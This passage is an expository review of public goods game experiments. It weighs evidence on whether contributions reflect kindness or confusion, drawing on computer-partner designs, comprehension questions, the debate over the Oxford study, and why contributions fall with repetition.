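If m is above 1, selfish and kind players alike should contribute everything, so anything less needs another explanation. At Caltech, Palfrey and Prisbrey found that players kept their tokens in only 4% of the decisions where contributing would have earned them more. But they also discuss a Japanese experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi where everyone had the same return throughout, equivalent to an m of about 1.4, and players contributed only 58% of their tokens. These players were in groups of seven and had 20 seconds for each decision, which may have led to more mistakes, though Palfrey and Prisbrey found no explanation satisfactory.

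Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) also made full contribution the selfish choice. Contributions rose but did not reach 100%, according to the summary in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*. Kümmerli and colleagues argue that neither selfishness nor kindness can explain the shortfall. They think people are reluctant to choose either extreme, giving too much when the best choice is zero and too little when it is everything. This account assumes that holding back is a mistake.

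Rivalry could produce the same result. With m = 1.2, contributing a token earns a player 0.2 more than keeping it, but every other member earns 1.2 more, so the contributor falls one token behind each of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who is level with the others would keep the token if α were above 0.2. Kümmerli and colleagues report that participants still saw the other members of their group as competitors.

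A later experiment is harder to explain by rivalry. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games in which the selfish choice was between zero and the full endowment, below the midpoint in one version and above it in the other. In both, some contributions lowered the earnings of both the player and the rest of the group, so neither a selfish nor a generous person should have chosen them.

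When the selfish choice was low, quick deciders contributed more than slow ones. Other researchers had seen this in the standard game and concluded that generosity is intuitive. But when the selfish choice was high, quick deciders contributed less than slow ones. The quick deciders' contributions were statistically indistinguishable between the two versions, and they were more likely than slow deciders to choose amounts that hurt everyone. Rivalry might explain giving too little in the high version, but it would not explain giving more than others in the low version.

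The same patterns appeared when Recalde and colleagues forced people to decide quickly or made them wait, so the results don't simply reflect the kind of person who decides fast. Quick deciders also gave less than slow ones in a linear game where contributing everything was the selfish choice. Slow deciders did respond to the payoffs in all these games. In the games with an intermediate selfish choice, they picked it more often than quick deciders did, and when they chose something else, their choice was more likely to make the group better off.

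## Contributions where no other person can benefit

Researchers can replace the other players with computers to test whether people contribute to help others or because they misread the payoffs. Nobody pays the computers, so a person who understands the game and contributes anyway cannot be trying to help the other players, repay them or even out earnings.

### Subtracting what people give to computers

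Some participants play with people, others play with computers, and the researchers compare the average contributions of the two groups. Suppose participants contribute 50% of their endowment when playing with people and 20% when playing with computers. The researchers then attribute 20 of the 50 percentage points, or 40% of contributions in the human groups, to confusion and the other 60% to social motives.

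This calculation assumes that people bring the same misunderstandings and habits to games with computers and games with people. If playing with computers makes it easier to notice that contributing loses money, contributions to computers will understate how much people give by mistake in human groups. If people share with computers out of habit, researchers will count that habit as confusion.

Houser and Kurzban ran this test with 52 students at the University of Arizona. Twenty played the ordinary game in five groups of four, with 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and m = 0.5. The other 32 each played with three computers. Their instructions called the computers "robots" and explained that the student's play would not affect the robots' choices. Before each round, these students also learned the computers' total contribution, so that they wouldn't mistake a change in it for a reaction to their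 own play. The total was what three people had given on average in the same round of the human game.

| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With people** | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| **With computers** | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |

Dividing 28.6 by 52.8 gives confusion a 54% share of all contributions. Houser and Kurzban also concluded that falling confusion explained the whole decline in the human groups. But subtracting contributions in the computer groups from those in the human groups leaves 16 points for social motives in the first round and 37 in the last, which would mean the students became much kinder as they played. The human figures come from only five groups, and their contributions fell unusually little. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment on the paper, add that nobody can test whether confused people learn the same way when playing with humans as with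 computers, and they treat the result as an upper limit on how much of the decline confusion explains.

Houser and Kurzban acknowledged other reasons why a student might give to a computer. Each token contributed cost the student half a cent and saved the experimenters half a cent, so students might have contributed out of generosity to the experimenters. They might also have wanted to avoid looking greedy, or might have understood the instructions without believing them. But in a questionnaire afterward, one student wrote that investing in the group exchange had brought a larger payoff, which suggests that this student misunderstood the rules.

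### Twins and sealed envelopes

The students who played with computers learned the others' total before choosing, while those who played with people learned it afterward. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005), in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, criticise this difference because seeing the total first could change what people do. They describe a design that avoids it by giving each person in a human group a "twin" who plays with computers. If Ann plays with Bob, Carl and Dee, her twin plays with three computers that repeat Bob's, Carl's and Dee's choices. After every round, Ann and her twin see the same contributions. The twin has a sealed envelope listing all the computers' choices and can open it at the end to check that the experimenters fixed them in advance.

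Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used this design with 160 students at Georgia State University. Half played with people and half with computers, in groups of four with m = 0.5. Over 25 rounds, students playing with people contributed 32.5% of their endowments, and those playing with computers contributed 16.8%. If contributions to computers reflect only confusion, then confusion accounts for 52% of contributions in the human groups. In the last round, students playing with computers still contributed 10%.

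People also gave less to computers that had given less in earlier rounds. Ferraro and Vossler call this herding. People who don't know which choice pays best take the other players' choices as a hint, even when those players are machines. In a focus group, many participants described the game as if it were an assurance game, in which contributing everything pays best if everyone else does too, but is risky if they don't. Someone who believes this will match the others purely to earn more money.

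Cotten and colleagues used computer partners to check Goeree and colleagues' evidence of altruism. They repeated the ten decisions with 23 students in human groups and 30 in groups with computers. The students gave an average of 8.8 of their 25 tokens to human groups and 6.7 to computers. Both sets of students gave more when the payoff rules assigned the other players a larger return, although the computers never received any money. Using the same kind of model as before, Cotten and colleagues estimated that a student would give up 5 cents to earn another person a dollar and 4 cents to earn a computer a dollar. Allowing for warm glow raised these estimates to 15 and 16 cents.

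These estimates show that fitting the model can produce an estimate of altruism even where altruism is impossible, but they come from too few students to show that people cared no more about humans than about machines. Raising m from 0.4 to 0.8 in groups of four increased contributions by similar amounts, 4.7 tokens when the other members were people and 5.0 when the other members were computers.

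Confusion can also distort comparisons between groups. Cotten and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that Ferraro, Daniel Rondeau and Gregory Poe had run with 85 students at Cornell University, each of whom had $12 to divide. Women gave $0.92 more than men when they played with people, but $1.24 more when they played with computers. Subtracting contributions in the computer game from those in the human game leaves $0.93 of social giving for men and $0.61 for women, whereas the human game alone would have suggested that women were more generous.

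### Matching a computer's contribution

These experiments measure how much people give, but not whether they match what others give. To test for matching, researchers had people fill in the strategy method's table of 21 conditional contributions with computers as the other players. Ferraro and Vossler did this with 40 people, and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, with 72 people in Oxford. The Oxford participants read the original instructions and then learned that they would first play a special case where three computers would choose at random and "only you will receive any money".

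In both experiments, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators, much as in earlier experiments with people.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also asked players whether someone who wants to earn the most in a round should consider what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, because contributing zero always earns the most. Conditional cooperators were more likely than free-riders to get this wrong, and people who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), a statement from Oxford University, Burton-Chellew says that many conditional cooperators seem to think generosity will make them money.

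In the blog post *Conditional cooperation: Kindness or confusion*, the economist Edward Cartwright (2016) disagrees. People deal with public goods all the time, while cooperating with a computer is odd. Cartwright therefore thinks it more likely that participants understood the game but did not take in the last part of the instructions, which said that the others were computers. Other experiments show that conditional cooperators change their behaviour when the incentives change, so participants who had noticed the computers should have behaved at least somewhat differently. Cartwright also doubts the question about earnings. Someone may answer "yes" because they are thinking of ordinary social situations, so the question may identify free-riders better than it identifies people who understand the game.

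### The same people with both kinds of partner

The Oxford researchers had to compare their participants' tables with those other people had filled in for earlier studies. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people at the University of Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Both tables counted for payment. Before the computer version, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer.

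| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution** | 34% | 30% |
| **Conditional cooperators** | 76% | 69% |
| **Exact matchers** | 10% | 8% |
| **Free-riders** | 10% | 17% |

Contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to people. Of the 638 participants who were conditional cooperators with people, 550 were also conditional cooperators with computers, and 61 gave the computers nothing. Only those 61, 7% of the whole sample, behaved exactly as one would expect of people who understand the game and match others' contributions out of fairness.

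The 7% is not an estimate of how many people care about others, because it excludes anyone who matches people token for token and gives computers half as much. Half of what such a person gives to people may come from concern for them. The small difference in average contributions is better evidence that concern for others had little effect on these tables.

Some participants filled in the human table first, some filled in the computer table first, and others saw both side by side on one screen. Under each arrangement, between 62% and 73% were conditional cooperators with the computers. This weakens Cartwright's objection, because the difference between the two kinds of partner is hard to miss when the tables are side by side. However, a referee of the paper pointed out that participants may not read a second set of instructions carefully, and suggested a control question to check. The referee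 also quoted a sentence from those instructions, "Everything else will take place in the same way as before", which participants may reasonably take to mean that they should fill in the table the same way too.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin also tested whether the starting entries in the table affected how much people contributed. Most participants saw empty boxes, but 64 people saw zeros already filled in and another 64 saw 20s. They could change any entry for free. When the boxes started at zero, 30% gave the computers nothing in every row, compared with one person out of 64 when the boxes started at 20. People who clearly understood that contributing to a computer wastes money would have submitted zeros in both cases. Still, 58% of the group that started with zeros replaced them with contributions that rose with the computers' average.

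### Habit or misunderstanding

People might match a computer's contributions out of habit. In everyday life, they return favours and do their share without working out what they give up, and a few lines of instructions about computers may not interrupt the habit. They may also be following a social norm absorbed so thoroughly that they apply it even when nobody benefits. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin cite a study in which people who said they had treated computers like humans also gave the computers more. That fits the habit explanation, but confused people who base their decisions on what the other players do might say the same.

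Their main reply is that a habit strong enough to make people give to computers would also make them give to anonymous strangers in a one-shot game. Researchers could then no longer treat giving to those strangers as a deliberate sacrifice for their benefit. They reply similarly to the suspicion that participants secretly believed the computers were people. Participants who distrust the instructions might also believe that their supposed human partners are computers. They also ask how surprising the results with people would have seemed if researchers had run the computer version first.

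This is a good objection to using the table to measure how much money people would knowingly give up for others. It doesn't show that people are confused, because someone can contribute out of habit and still know, if asked, that keeping the tokens pays more. Outside the laboratory, a habit of doing one's share could affect how people treat their neighbours or colleagues, while a mistake about an experimenter's payoff formula probably wouldn't.

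Researchers also can't use subtraction to work out how much people would contribute if they all understood the game. Suppose a participant wrongly believes contributing pays best, and gives 10 tokens to people and 10 to computers. The researchers attribute all 10 tokens given to people to confusion. But if someone explained the payoffs, this participant might stop giving to computers and still give 10 tokens to people, out of kindness. The test does show how much of people's giving happens even when nobody can benefit, which is enough to show that a contribution alone is poor evidence of concern for others.

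### Wording and the table itself

Some of the confusion may come from how experimenters describe the game. Houser and Kurzban's instructions called it a study of "investment behavior" and promised a considerable amount of money to students who made good investment decisions. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West suspect that the word "invest" suggests a risky venture that pays off only if others join in. They also think that people who fill in a table with a contribution for each level of the others' contributions get the impression that their answers should vary.

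One of Cotten's co-authors tried more open wording with two classes at the University of Tennessee. The instructions said that the researchers were asking for voluntary contributions to a public good, and that it was perfectly reasonable to give nothing. Only 3 of 25 students failed to identify zero as the choice that would earn them the most, compared with 30% of Ferraro and Vossler's participants. The students still contributed about 50% of their endowments at first and 40% in the tenth round. Because there was no comparison group, this doesn't show how the wording affected contributions, but it suggests that people may keep giving after they learn that giving costs them money.

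### Removing the reasons to match one at a time

Peter Katuščák and Tomáš Miklánek studied matching without using computer partners. They had 191 students in Prague play in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and m = 0.75. Their instructions used "contribute" instead of "invest", and students could try different contributions on a simulator that showed what everyone would earn.

Each student filled in four tables, in an order that varied by student. In the first version, the average in the table was what the other three members chose to contribute, as usual. In the second, people outside the group chose what the other members had to contribute, so there was no kindness to repay. In the third, a computer chose the members' contributions at random, so there was also no human choice to copy. The other members were still real people with money at stake, so a student who disliked unequal earnings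 still had a reason to match. In the fourth, the average came from random numbers unrelated to anyone's contributions.

Katuščák and Miklánek measured matching by how much a student's contribution rose, on average, for each extra token in the table's average:

| Source of the average in the table | Remaining reasons to match | Rise per token | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group members' own choices** | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion | 0.495 | 57.6% |
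| **Choices of people outside the group** | Conformity, inequality aversion, confusion | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| **Computer's choices for the members** | Inequality aversion, confusion | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| **Unrelated random numbers** | Confusion | 0.322 | 40.8% |

"Confusion" in this table includes anchoring, a tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. The drop from one row to the next gives the share of matching that each motive explains. Reciprocity accounts for about 0.5%, conformity for about 10% and inequality aversion for about 24%. The remaining 65% is matching to a meaningless number. The drop for conformity was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The split might differ in the standard game, because matching costs less when m is 0.75 than when it is 0.4.

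Students who saw the meaningless table first matched even more strongly, with a rise of 0.473 per token, so the matching cannot be due only to students repeating their answers from a meaningful table without noticing that the numbers no longer meant anything. Some students may have thought the experimenters wanted to see rising numbers. Katuščák and Miklánek used another team's measurements of how much people try to please experimenters to estimate that this could explain at most about a fifth of the matching to meaningless numbers.

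They then ran a second experiment in which 60 people filled in only the usual table and another 60 filled in only the meaningless one. This time they told participants outright that the average in the meaningless table was unrelated to the other members' contributions, and everyone took a quiz. The rise was 0.475 in the usual table and 0.282 in the meaningless one, which puts confusion's share at 59%. Among people who answered every quiz question about the table correctly, the figures were 0.542 and 0.243, for a share of 45%. That comparison is less reliable, because people who do well on one version's quiz may differ from those who do well on the other's.

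These shares leave more room for social motives than the Lausanne results do. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that contributions also rose with the computers' average in Wang and colleagues' later replication of the Oxford study. The results may differ partly because a meaningless number also removes some of the confusion. Someone who mistakes the game for an assurance game has a selfish reason to match what the others really contribute, whether they are people or computers, but no reason to match an unrelated number. Katuščák and Miklánek's method would count that person's matching as inequality aversion, so the 24% they attribute to it may be too high.

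## Tests of whether players understand the game

People who contribute to computers may be confused, or they may be acting out of habit. One way to find out is to ask them how the game works. Many experimenters do this before play starts, and some ask again afterwards. The share of participants who misunderstood the game has ranged from 2.5% to about three-quarters, depending on the experiment and the question. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the questions cover.

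### Four questions about one game

Take the four-player game with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. A quiz could test at least four kinds of knowledge:

| What it tests | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff arithmetic** | You contribute 10 tokens and the other three contribute 30 in total. How much do you earn? | 26 |
| **Selfish optimum** | The other three contribute 30 in total. Which contribution earns you the most? | 0 |
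| **Group optimum** | How much should each member contribute for the group to earn the most? | 20 |
| **Dependence on others** | Does the contribution that earns you the most depend on what the others contribute? | No |

Control questions usually test arithmetic. A participant can reach 26 by following the formula (10 + 0.4 × 40) and never notice that contributing nothing would have earned 32. Someone could therefore pass the arithmetic question while holding any of these mistaken beliefs:

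| Mistaken belief | Selfish optimum | Group optimum | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributing everything always earns me the most** | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Contributing earns me the most if the others give a lot** | Right or wrong | Right | Wrong |
| **If I give more, the others will give more in this same round** | Right | Right | Wrong |
| **Keeping everything is best for the group too** | Right | Wrong | Right |

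A person who wrongly thinks that contributing everything always pays best will still say, correctly, that the best choice doesn't depend on the others. The question about the selfish optimum fixes the others' total at 30, so even a person who hopes to influence them will answer it correctly.

Asking people whether they understood the game is less useful than testing them, because people who misread the payoffs without noticing will say that they understood. Only 2.8% of participants told Struwe and colleagues that they had not fully understood the decision.

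### Wrong answers from people who passed the quiz

The largest of these tests comes from Denmark. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, studied how the wording of the game affects what people believe about its incentives. *Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes* (2017), by the same team, describes the procedure. Statistics Denmark invited 18,027 randomly selected people aged 18 to 80 to take part online. Participants played in groups of four, with 50 kroner (about €6.70) each and m = 0.5. Before playing, they had to calculate their earnings for several combinations of contributions, and they could use a profit calculator throughout.

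After the games, players answered six more questions, each worth 5 kroner for a correct answer. In three of them, players had to say how much someone who cares only about their own payoff would contribute if the others gave 0, 25 or 50 kroner on average. The correct answer is always 0. The other three covered the same three cases for someone who cares only about the other members' payoffs, and the correct answer is always 50.

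Asking about three different averages can show what kind of mistake a person is making. Someone who thinks that matching pays best would answer 0, 25 and 50 to the questions about the selfish person, while someone who thinks that contributing always pays best would answer 50 every time. The questions are also about an imaginary person, so generous participants can answer without saying what they would do themselves.

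Strømland and colleagues report that about 40% of the 2,042 participants gave a wrong answer about the selfish choice, although all had passed the earlier control questions. Evidently, people can pass a quiz on payoff arithmetic without knowing which choice pays best.

The Danish experiment had two versions. In the "give" version, participants started with 50 kroner and decided how much to put into the common pool. In the "take" version, the 50 kroner started in the pool and participants decided how much to withdraw. The payoffs were identical, since withdrawing 20 kroner leaves 30 in the pool, just as contributing 30 does. But the wording affected how many people misunderstood the incentives. It also affected how people filled in the table of conditional contributions, but this difference was no longer significant once Fosgaard and colleagues removed the people who had misunderstood.

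When changing a game's wording changes cooperation, the cause may therefore be a change in understanding, not in willingness to cooperate. But removing so many participants makes any difference harder to detect, and because the wording influenced who misunderstood, the people who remained in the two versions may have differed in other ways. Wording can also matter for reasons other than misunderstanding. In *Understanding the Nature of Cooperation Variability* (2013), the same researchers found that wording had only a small effect on average cooperation but a substantial effect on how much people differed from one another. They traced this almost entirely to differences in what participants expected others to do.

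### Longer instructions and lower scores

If poor instructions cause confusion, better ones might remove it. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) compared three sets of instructions among 935 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants played once online, in groups of four, with 40 pence each and m = 0.5. After contributing, they answered which contribution earns the individual the most and which earns the group the most, and received 20 pence for each correct answer. Isler and colleagues counted participants as understanding the dilemma only if they got both right.

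| Instructions | Content | Understood the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 202 words, ending with two examples | 43.3% |
| **Long** | 730 words, with formulas and numerical calculations | 31.8% |
| **Interactive** | An on-screen calculator showing everyone's earnings | 51.4% |

The long instructions, modeled on those that economists often use in laboratories, produced the worst scores. People reading alone at home may skim several hundred words of formulas that they would work through in a laboratory. People who used the calculator did better, but almost half of them still failed.

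These failure rates are not unusual for online experiments. By the same standard, 45.6% of participants failed in the experiment that Isler and colleagues set out to improve, and 35.9% failed when 21 laboratories replicated it.

People who misunderstood did not contribute significantly more or less than people who understood, whichever instructions they had read. This differs from the Oxford study described in the previous section, where people who misunderstood tended to contribute more. The result seems to count against confusion as a cause of contributions, but a pass-or-fail score could hide an effect because it combines opposite mistakes. People fail if they think that contributing earns them the most, which is a reason to give everything, or if they think that keeping everything is best for the group, which is a reason to give nothing. The effects of these mistakes could cancel out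 in the average. The estimate is also imprecise. For the short instructions, a regression put the contributions of people who understood about 4 percentage points below those of people who misunderstood, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 points lower to 13 points higher.

### Deciding in a hurry

People might also misunderstand the game because they decide too quickly. Isler and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to contribute within ten seconds or to think for at least ten seconds first. They then randomly assigned participants again to one of these two conditions for the questions about the game. Participants who had to answer quickly were not significantly less likely to understand the dilemma.

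Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?*, reached the same conclusion without a quiz. They had each participant play with people and with computers, and treated any contribution in the games with computers as a sign of confusion. Nearly 50% of participants contributed in those games. Limiting decisions to seven seconds did not raise that share.

These results suggest that people mostly misunderstand the game while reading about it, before they reach the decision screen. People who decided quickly in Recalde and colleagues' experiments made more mistakes, but the selfish choice there was usually to contribute only part of the endowment, so they may have needed more time to find it.

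Both teams also tested whether people are more generous when they act on intuition. With the short instructions, participants under time pressure gave 7.4 percentage points more than those who had to wait. The 95% confidence interval (−0.2 to 15.1) included zero, but the difference was significant in a rank test. Goeschl and Lohse found instead that people under time pressure were more likely to give nothing. Time pressure reduced average contributions only among participants they did not classify as confused.

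Different amounts of confusion in the two samples could explain why the two teams' effects differed in size, but they don't easily explain why the effects went in opposite directions. With the short instructions, Isler and colleagues also found a significant effect only among people who understood the dilemma, and those people gave more when they had to hurry.

### Telling players which choice pays best

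Experimenters at a laboratory in Munich explained the game's incentives to some participants instead of trying to measure whether they understood them. The 93 undergraduates played in groups of three, with 20 points each and m = 0.5. Everyone read the standard instructions, answered 16 control questions and then saw the correct answers. Some participants also read a paragraph explaining that contributing zero maximises a person's own income whatever the others do, that the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, and that anyone who contributes more than the others earns less than they do.

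The participants then made one unconditional contribution, filled in the table of conditional contributions, and played ten rounds in fixed groups. The extra paragraph had no significant effect on any of these decisions. The share of conditional cooperators was almost the same with and without it. The experimenters concluded that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain why people contribute.

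With 93 people, however, the experiment could detect only large effects. Participants with the standard instructions contributed 9.2 points on average in the unconditional decision. The experiment had an 80% chance of finding a significant effect only if the extra paragraph lowered that figure by at least 3.8 points, or about 41%. A paragraph that removed all confusion would probably have had a detectable effect if confusion accounted for half of all contributions, as several experiments with computer partners suggest, but probably not if it accounted for a quarter.

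It is also unclear how much the paragraph taught people, because those who read it did no better on the control questions. They may have already known the answers, or read the paragraph without taking it in. The paragraph could have both lowered and raised contributions. Learning that contributing nothing pays best should reduce mistaken contributions, but a reminder that everyone gains when all contribute fully might encourage people to give.

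### The exchange over the Oxford study

*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, directly challenged the Oxford study. Wang and colleagues ran two modified versions of that study with more training. Participants received feedback on ten control questions and had to answer them all correctly before continuing. Wang and colleagues then added a new question about the selfish optimum. They asked participants how much they should contribute to maximise their own benefit in a one-shot game if the other members of their group contributed 30 units, and told them that their actual contribution could be different.

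Only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other misunderstood the game by this measure. People contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of contributor types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that contributions to human groups mainly reflect social preferences, and suggested that people who gave to computers were mostly following social norms. Shandong University's *Professor Li Jianbiao's Research Group Makes New Progress in Resolving Cooperative Confusion* (2025) describes the main advance as separating what participants understand from what they do.

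Two critical letters followed. In one, Strømland and colleagues pointed out that Wang and colleagues had also asked the Oxford study's question about dependence on others. In the second study, 74% of participants got it wrong, even though they had passed the training quiz. Wang and colleagues had dismissed this question as "not directly relevant to the misunderstanding of the game". Strømland and colleagues replied that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. They added that only the Oxford question would detect the mistaken belief that a player's contribution can influence what the others give in the same round.

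Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between answers to the Oxford question and contributor types. Strømland and colleagues objected that the sample was far too small to show one. It had 72 people, of whom only about 19 answered correctly. In the much larger Danish sample, people who misunderstood the game had a substantially different mix of types.

In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) questioned whether Wang and colleagues could attribute the low level of misunderstanding to their ten questions and feedback. The study had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so nobody can tell whether the training reduced confusion or the new question was easier. Participants had also given substantial amounts to the computers, which Fosgaard and Wengström thought hard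 to reconcile with the claim that confusion is unimportant. They preferred the six Danish questions, which had revealed mistakes about both the selfish choice and the choice that is best for others. They added that confusion varies with wording. For example, people gave less to computers when Ferraro and Vossler called contributions donations instead of investments.

Wang and colleagues answered both letters, in *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024). They argue in both replies that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation, and in the first they add that experimenters should minimise it instead.

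Minimising confusion is good advice for new experiments, but it doesn't settle how much confusion there was in earlier experiments with less training, which produced most of the disputed evidence. Experimenters also need to be able to tell when they have succeeded, and that depends on which comprehension question they trust.

### What each question can detect

Wang and colleagues' question is clear, and it separates knowing which choice earns the most from wanting to make that choice. But it covers only one case, so someone who wrongly thinks that contributing is profitable when the others give nearly everything could still answer it correctly. Participants also answered it after ten questions with feedback. Those who can find the selfish choice when prompted may not have thought of it when they decided how much to give.

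The Oxford question covers every case at once, but a wrong answer to it is harder to interpret. The person could believe that matching the others earns more money, expect to influence them, or, as Cartwright suggested, be thinking of ordinary social life. The 74% figure doesn't show how many people made each mistake.

The belief about influence gives a selfish person a reason to contribute in an ordinary game, where everyone contributes at the same time, but it should make no difference in the table of conditional contributions, where each row fixes the others' average. The question about a fixed contribution of 30 units is therefore a better check on the table, since it is closer to what participants had to decide. The Danish questions would be better still, because they cover low, middle and high contributions.

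### Correcting mistakes or teaching a norm

If Wang and colleagues are right that nearly all of their participants knew that contributing nothing paid best, those who gave to computers anyway must have had some other reason. They may plausibly have been following a norm. But a norm, like a habit, could also lead them to give to people. The finding would therefore count against confusion as an explanation for contributions, but it would not show that contributions measure only concern for others.

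Training could strengthen a norm of contributing. To answer control questions, participants often have to work out what everyone earns if nobody contributes and if everybody does. After several such questions, they may conclude that the experimenter hopes they will contribute. If training corrects mistakes and also encourages cooperation, average contributions might hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that participants had made no mistakes.

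To separate these effects, an experimenter could give participants either a little training or a lot, and have both groups play with humans and with computers. If training only corrects mistakes, it should lower contributions to computers, and also contributions to humans if those were partly mistaken. If it also teaches a norm, contributions to humans could hold steady or rise. The Munich experimenters varied the information but used only human partners, while Wang and colleagues used both kinds of partner but gave everyone the extra training.

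Goeschl and Lohse report that when Ferraro and Vossler gave participants a table showing the payoffs, the share who contributed anything to computers fell from 60% to 15%. The table didn't change who benefits from a contribution, so people following a norm of contributing to any group, human or not, should have kept contributing. The size of the drop suggests that most of the contributions to computers were mistakes that people stopped making once they could see what each choice would earn.

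## Why contributions fall when the game is repeated

Groups usually begin a repeated public goods game by contributing about half of their money and end by giving much less. One main explanation is that people will contribute if others do, but give slightly less than the others, so each round's average is lower than the last. This can happen even if everyone understands the game. The other explanation is that people start out mistaken about the payoffs and gradually learn from their own earnings that contributing costs them money.

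### Two rules that produce a decline

Suppose everyone gives 80% of the previous round's average. If the average starts at 10 tokens, it falls to 8, then 6.4, and reaches 1.3 by the tenth round. In general, a player who matches imperfectly contributes

k × (the average the player expects from the others),

with k below 1. If players expect the others to repeat the last round's average, contributions shrink by the factor k every round. Nobody in the group has to be a free-rider, and nobody has to learn anything about the payoffs.

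A player who learns from earnings compares recent rounds. *Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Goods Games* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2009) uses a simple version of this rule, in which the player looks at the last two rounds. If the larger contribution earned more, the player next picks at random from the amounts above the midpoint of the two contributions. If the smaller one earned more, the player picks from the amounts below the midpoint. If the contributions or the earnings were equal, the player picks any amount.

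Suppose a player with 20 tokens and m = 0.4 gives 10 tokens in one round and 6 in the next. If the other three give a total of 30 in both rounds, the player's earnings rise from 26 to 28.4, and under the rule the next contribution will be between 0 and 8. But if the others' total drops from 30 to 20, the player's earnings fall to 24.4, and the next contribution will be between 8 and 20, even though giving less was the right choice. Learning this way can take many rounds because other people's choices often hide the effect of a player's own.

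The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Imperfect matching | Learning from earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Players see others' contributions but not their own earnings** | Contributions fall as usual | Contributions fall more slowly |
| **Players don't know that other people are involved** | No reason to fall | Contributions still fall |
| **Larger groups or a higher m** | Same pace, if people match as before | Slower fall |
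| **Free-riders leave the group** | Slower fall | Little change |

### Simulating the decline from people's own tables

Fischbacher and Gächter tested whether imperfect matching is enough to produce the decline. Their 140 students filled in the table of conditional contributions and also played ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. The groups changed every round, which left little reason to contribute strategically. In each round, the students guessed the average contribution of the other three members and earned about 80 cents for an exact guess. A student who wrote in the table that they would give 5 tokens if the others averaged 8 should give 5 in any round where they expect an average of 8.

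Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round. Expectations fell too, and were nearly always higher than what people went on to give. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that expectations changed according to this rule:

expectation = 0.12 + 0.57 × previous expectation + 0.42 × others' last contribution

Contributions followed

contribution = −0.47 + 0.24 × amount in the student's table + 0.67 × expectation.

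If the tables had predicted behaviour perfectly, the 0.24 would have been 1 and the 0.67 would have been 0. Students were more generous than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. The average table gave about 1 token plus 0.43 for each token the others gave. A student with that table who expected the others to give 8 tokens would contribute about 5.9, or 74% of what they expected. If everyone behaved like this student, expectations would fall by about 11% per round.

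In the simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter replaced each student with a player who started from the student's real first-round choice. When these players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions hardly changed, so growing pessimism alone could not explain the decline. When the players used the students' own tables and the two estimated rules, their contributions followed the real ones closely in all six sessions. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds, when real contributions kept falling and the simulated ones levelled off. Contributions fall even when there are no free-riders, although free-riders speed up the decline.

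The simulations' close fit is weaker evidence for the two rules than it seems, because the rules came from the same ten rounds that the simulations reproduce. The tables were measured separately, but they don't show whether people match others' contributions out of fairness or by mistake.

One result counts against learning. In half of the sessions, students played the ten rounds before filling in the table. If playing had taught them that contributing loses money, many more of them should have entered only zeros in those sessions. But 18 of about 70 students did so after playing, compared with 14 of about 70 who had not yet played, and the tables overall did not differ significantly. Later evidence favors learning. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that people matched others' contributions less as they gained experience, and that changing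 beliefs alone could not explain the decline.

### Playing without knowing it

To find out what learning does by itself, Burton-Chellew and West hid the game from the people playing it. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) summarises their first such experiment, from 2013. Participants chose how many virtual coins to put into a "black box" that would return an uncertain number of coins, and they saw only their own earnings. They didn't know that they were playing an ordinary public goods game with one another, so they could not have been contributing to help anyone, to be fair or to follow a norm of doing their share.

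Contributions began at 40% to 50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth and last round. Contributions were similar among people who knew what game they were playing and saw one another's contributions. In both versions, most people gave nothing in the last round, and about 4% still gave everything.

Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that two groups can contribute the same amount on average for different reasons. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, therefore compared rules for predicting individual choices. People responded to their own earnings in every version of the game. They also responded to others' contributions when they could see them, but not when they could also see others' earnings.

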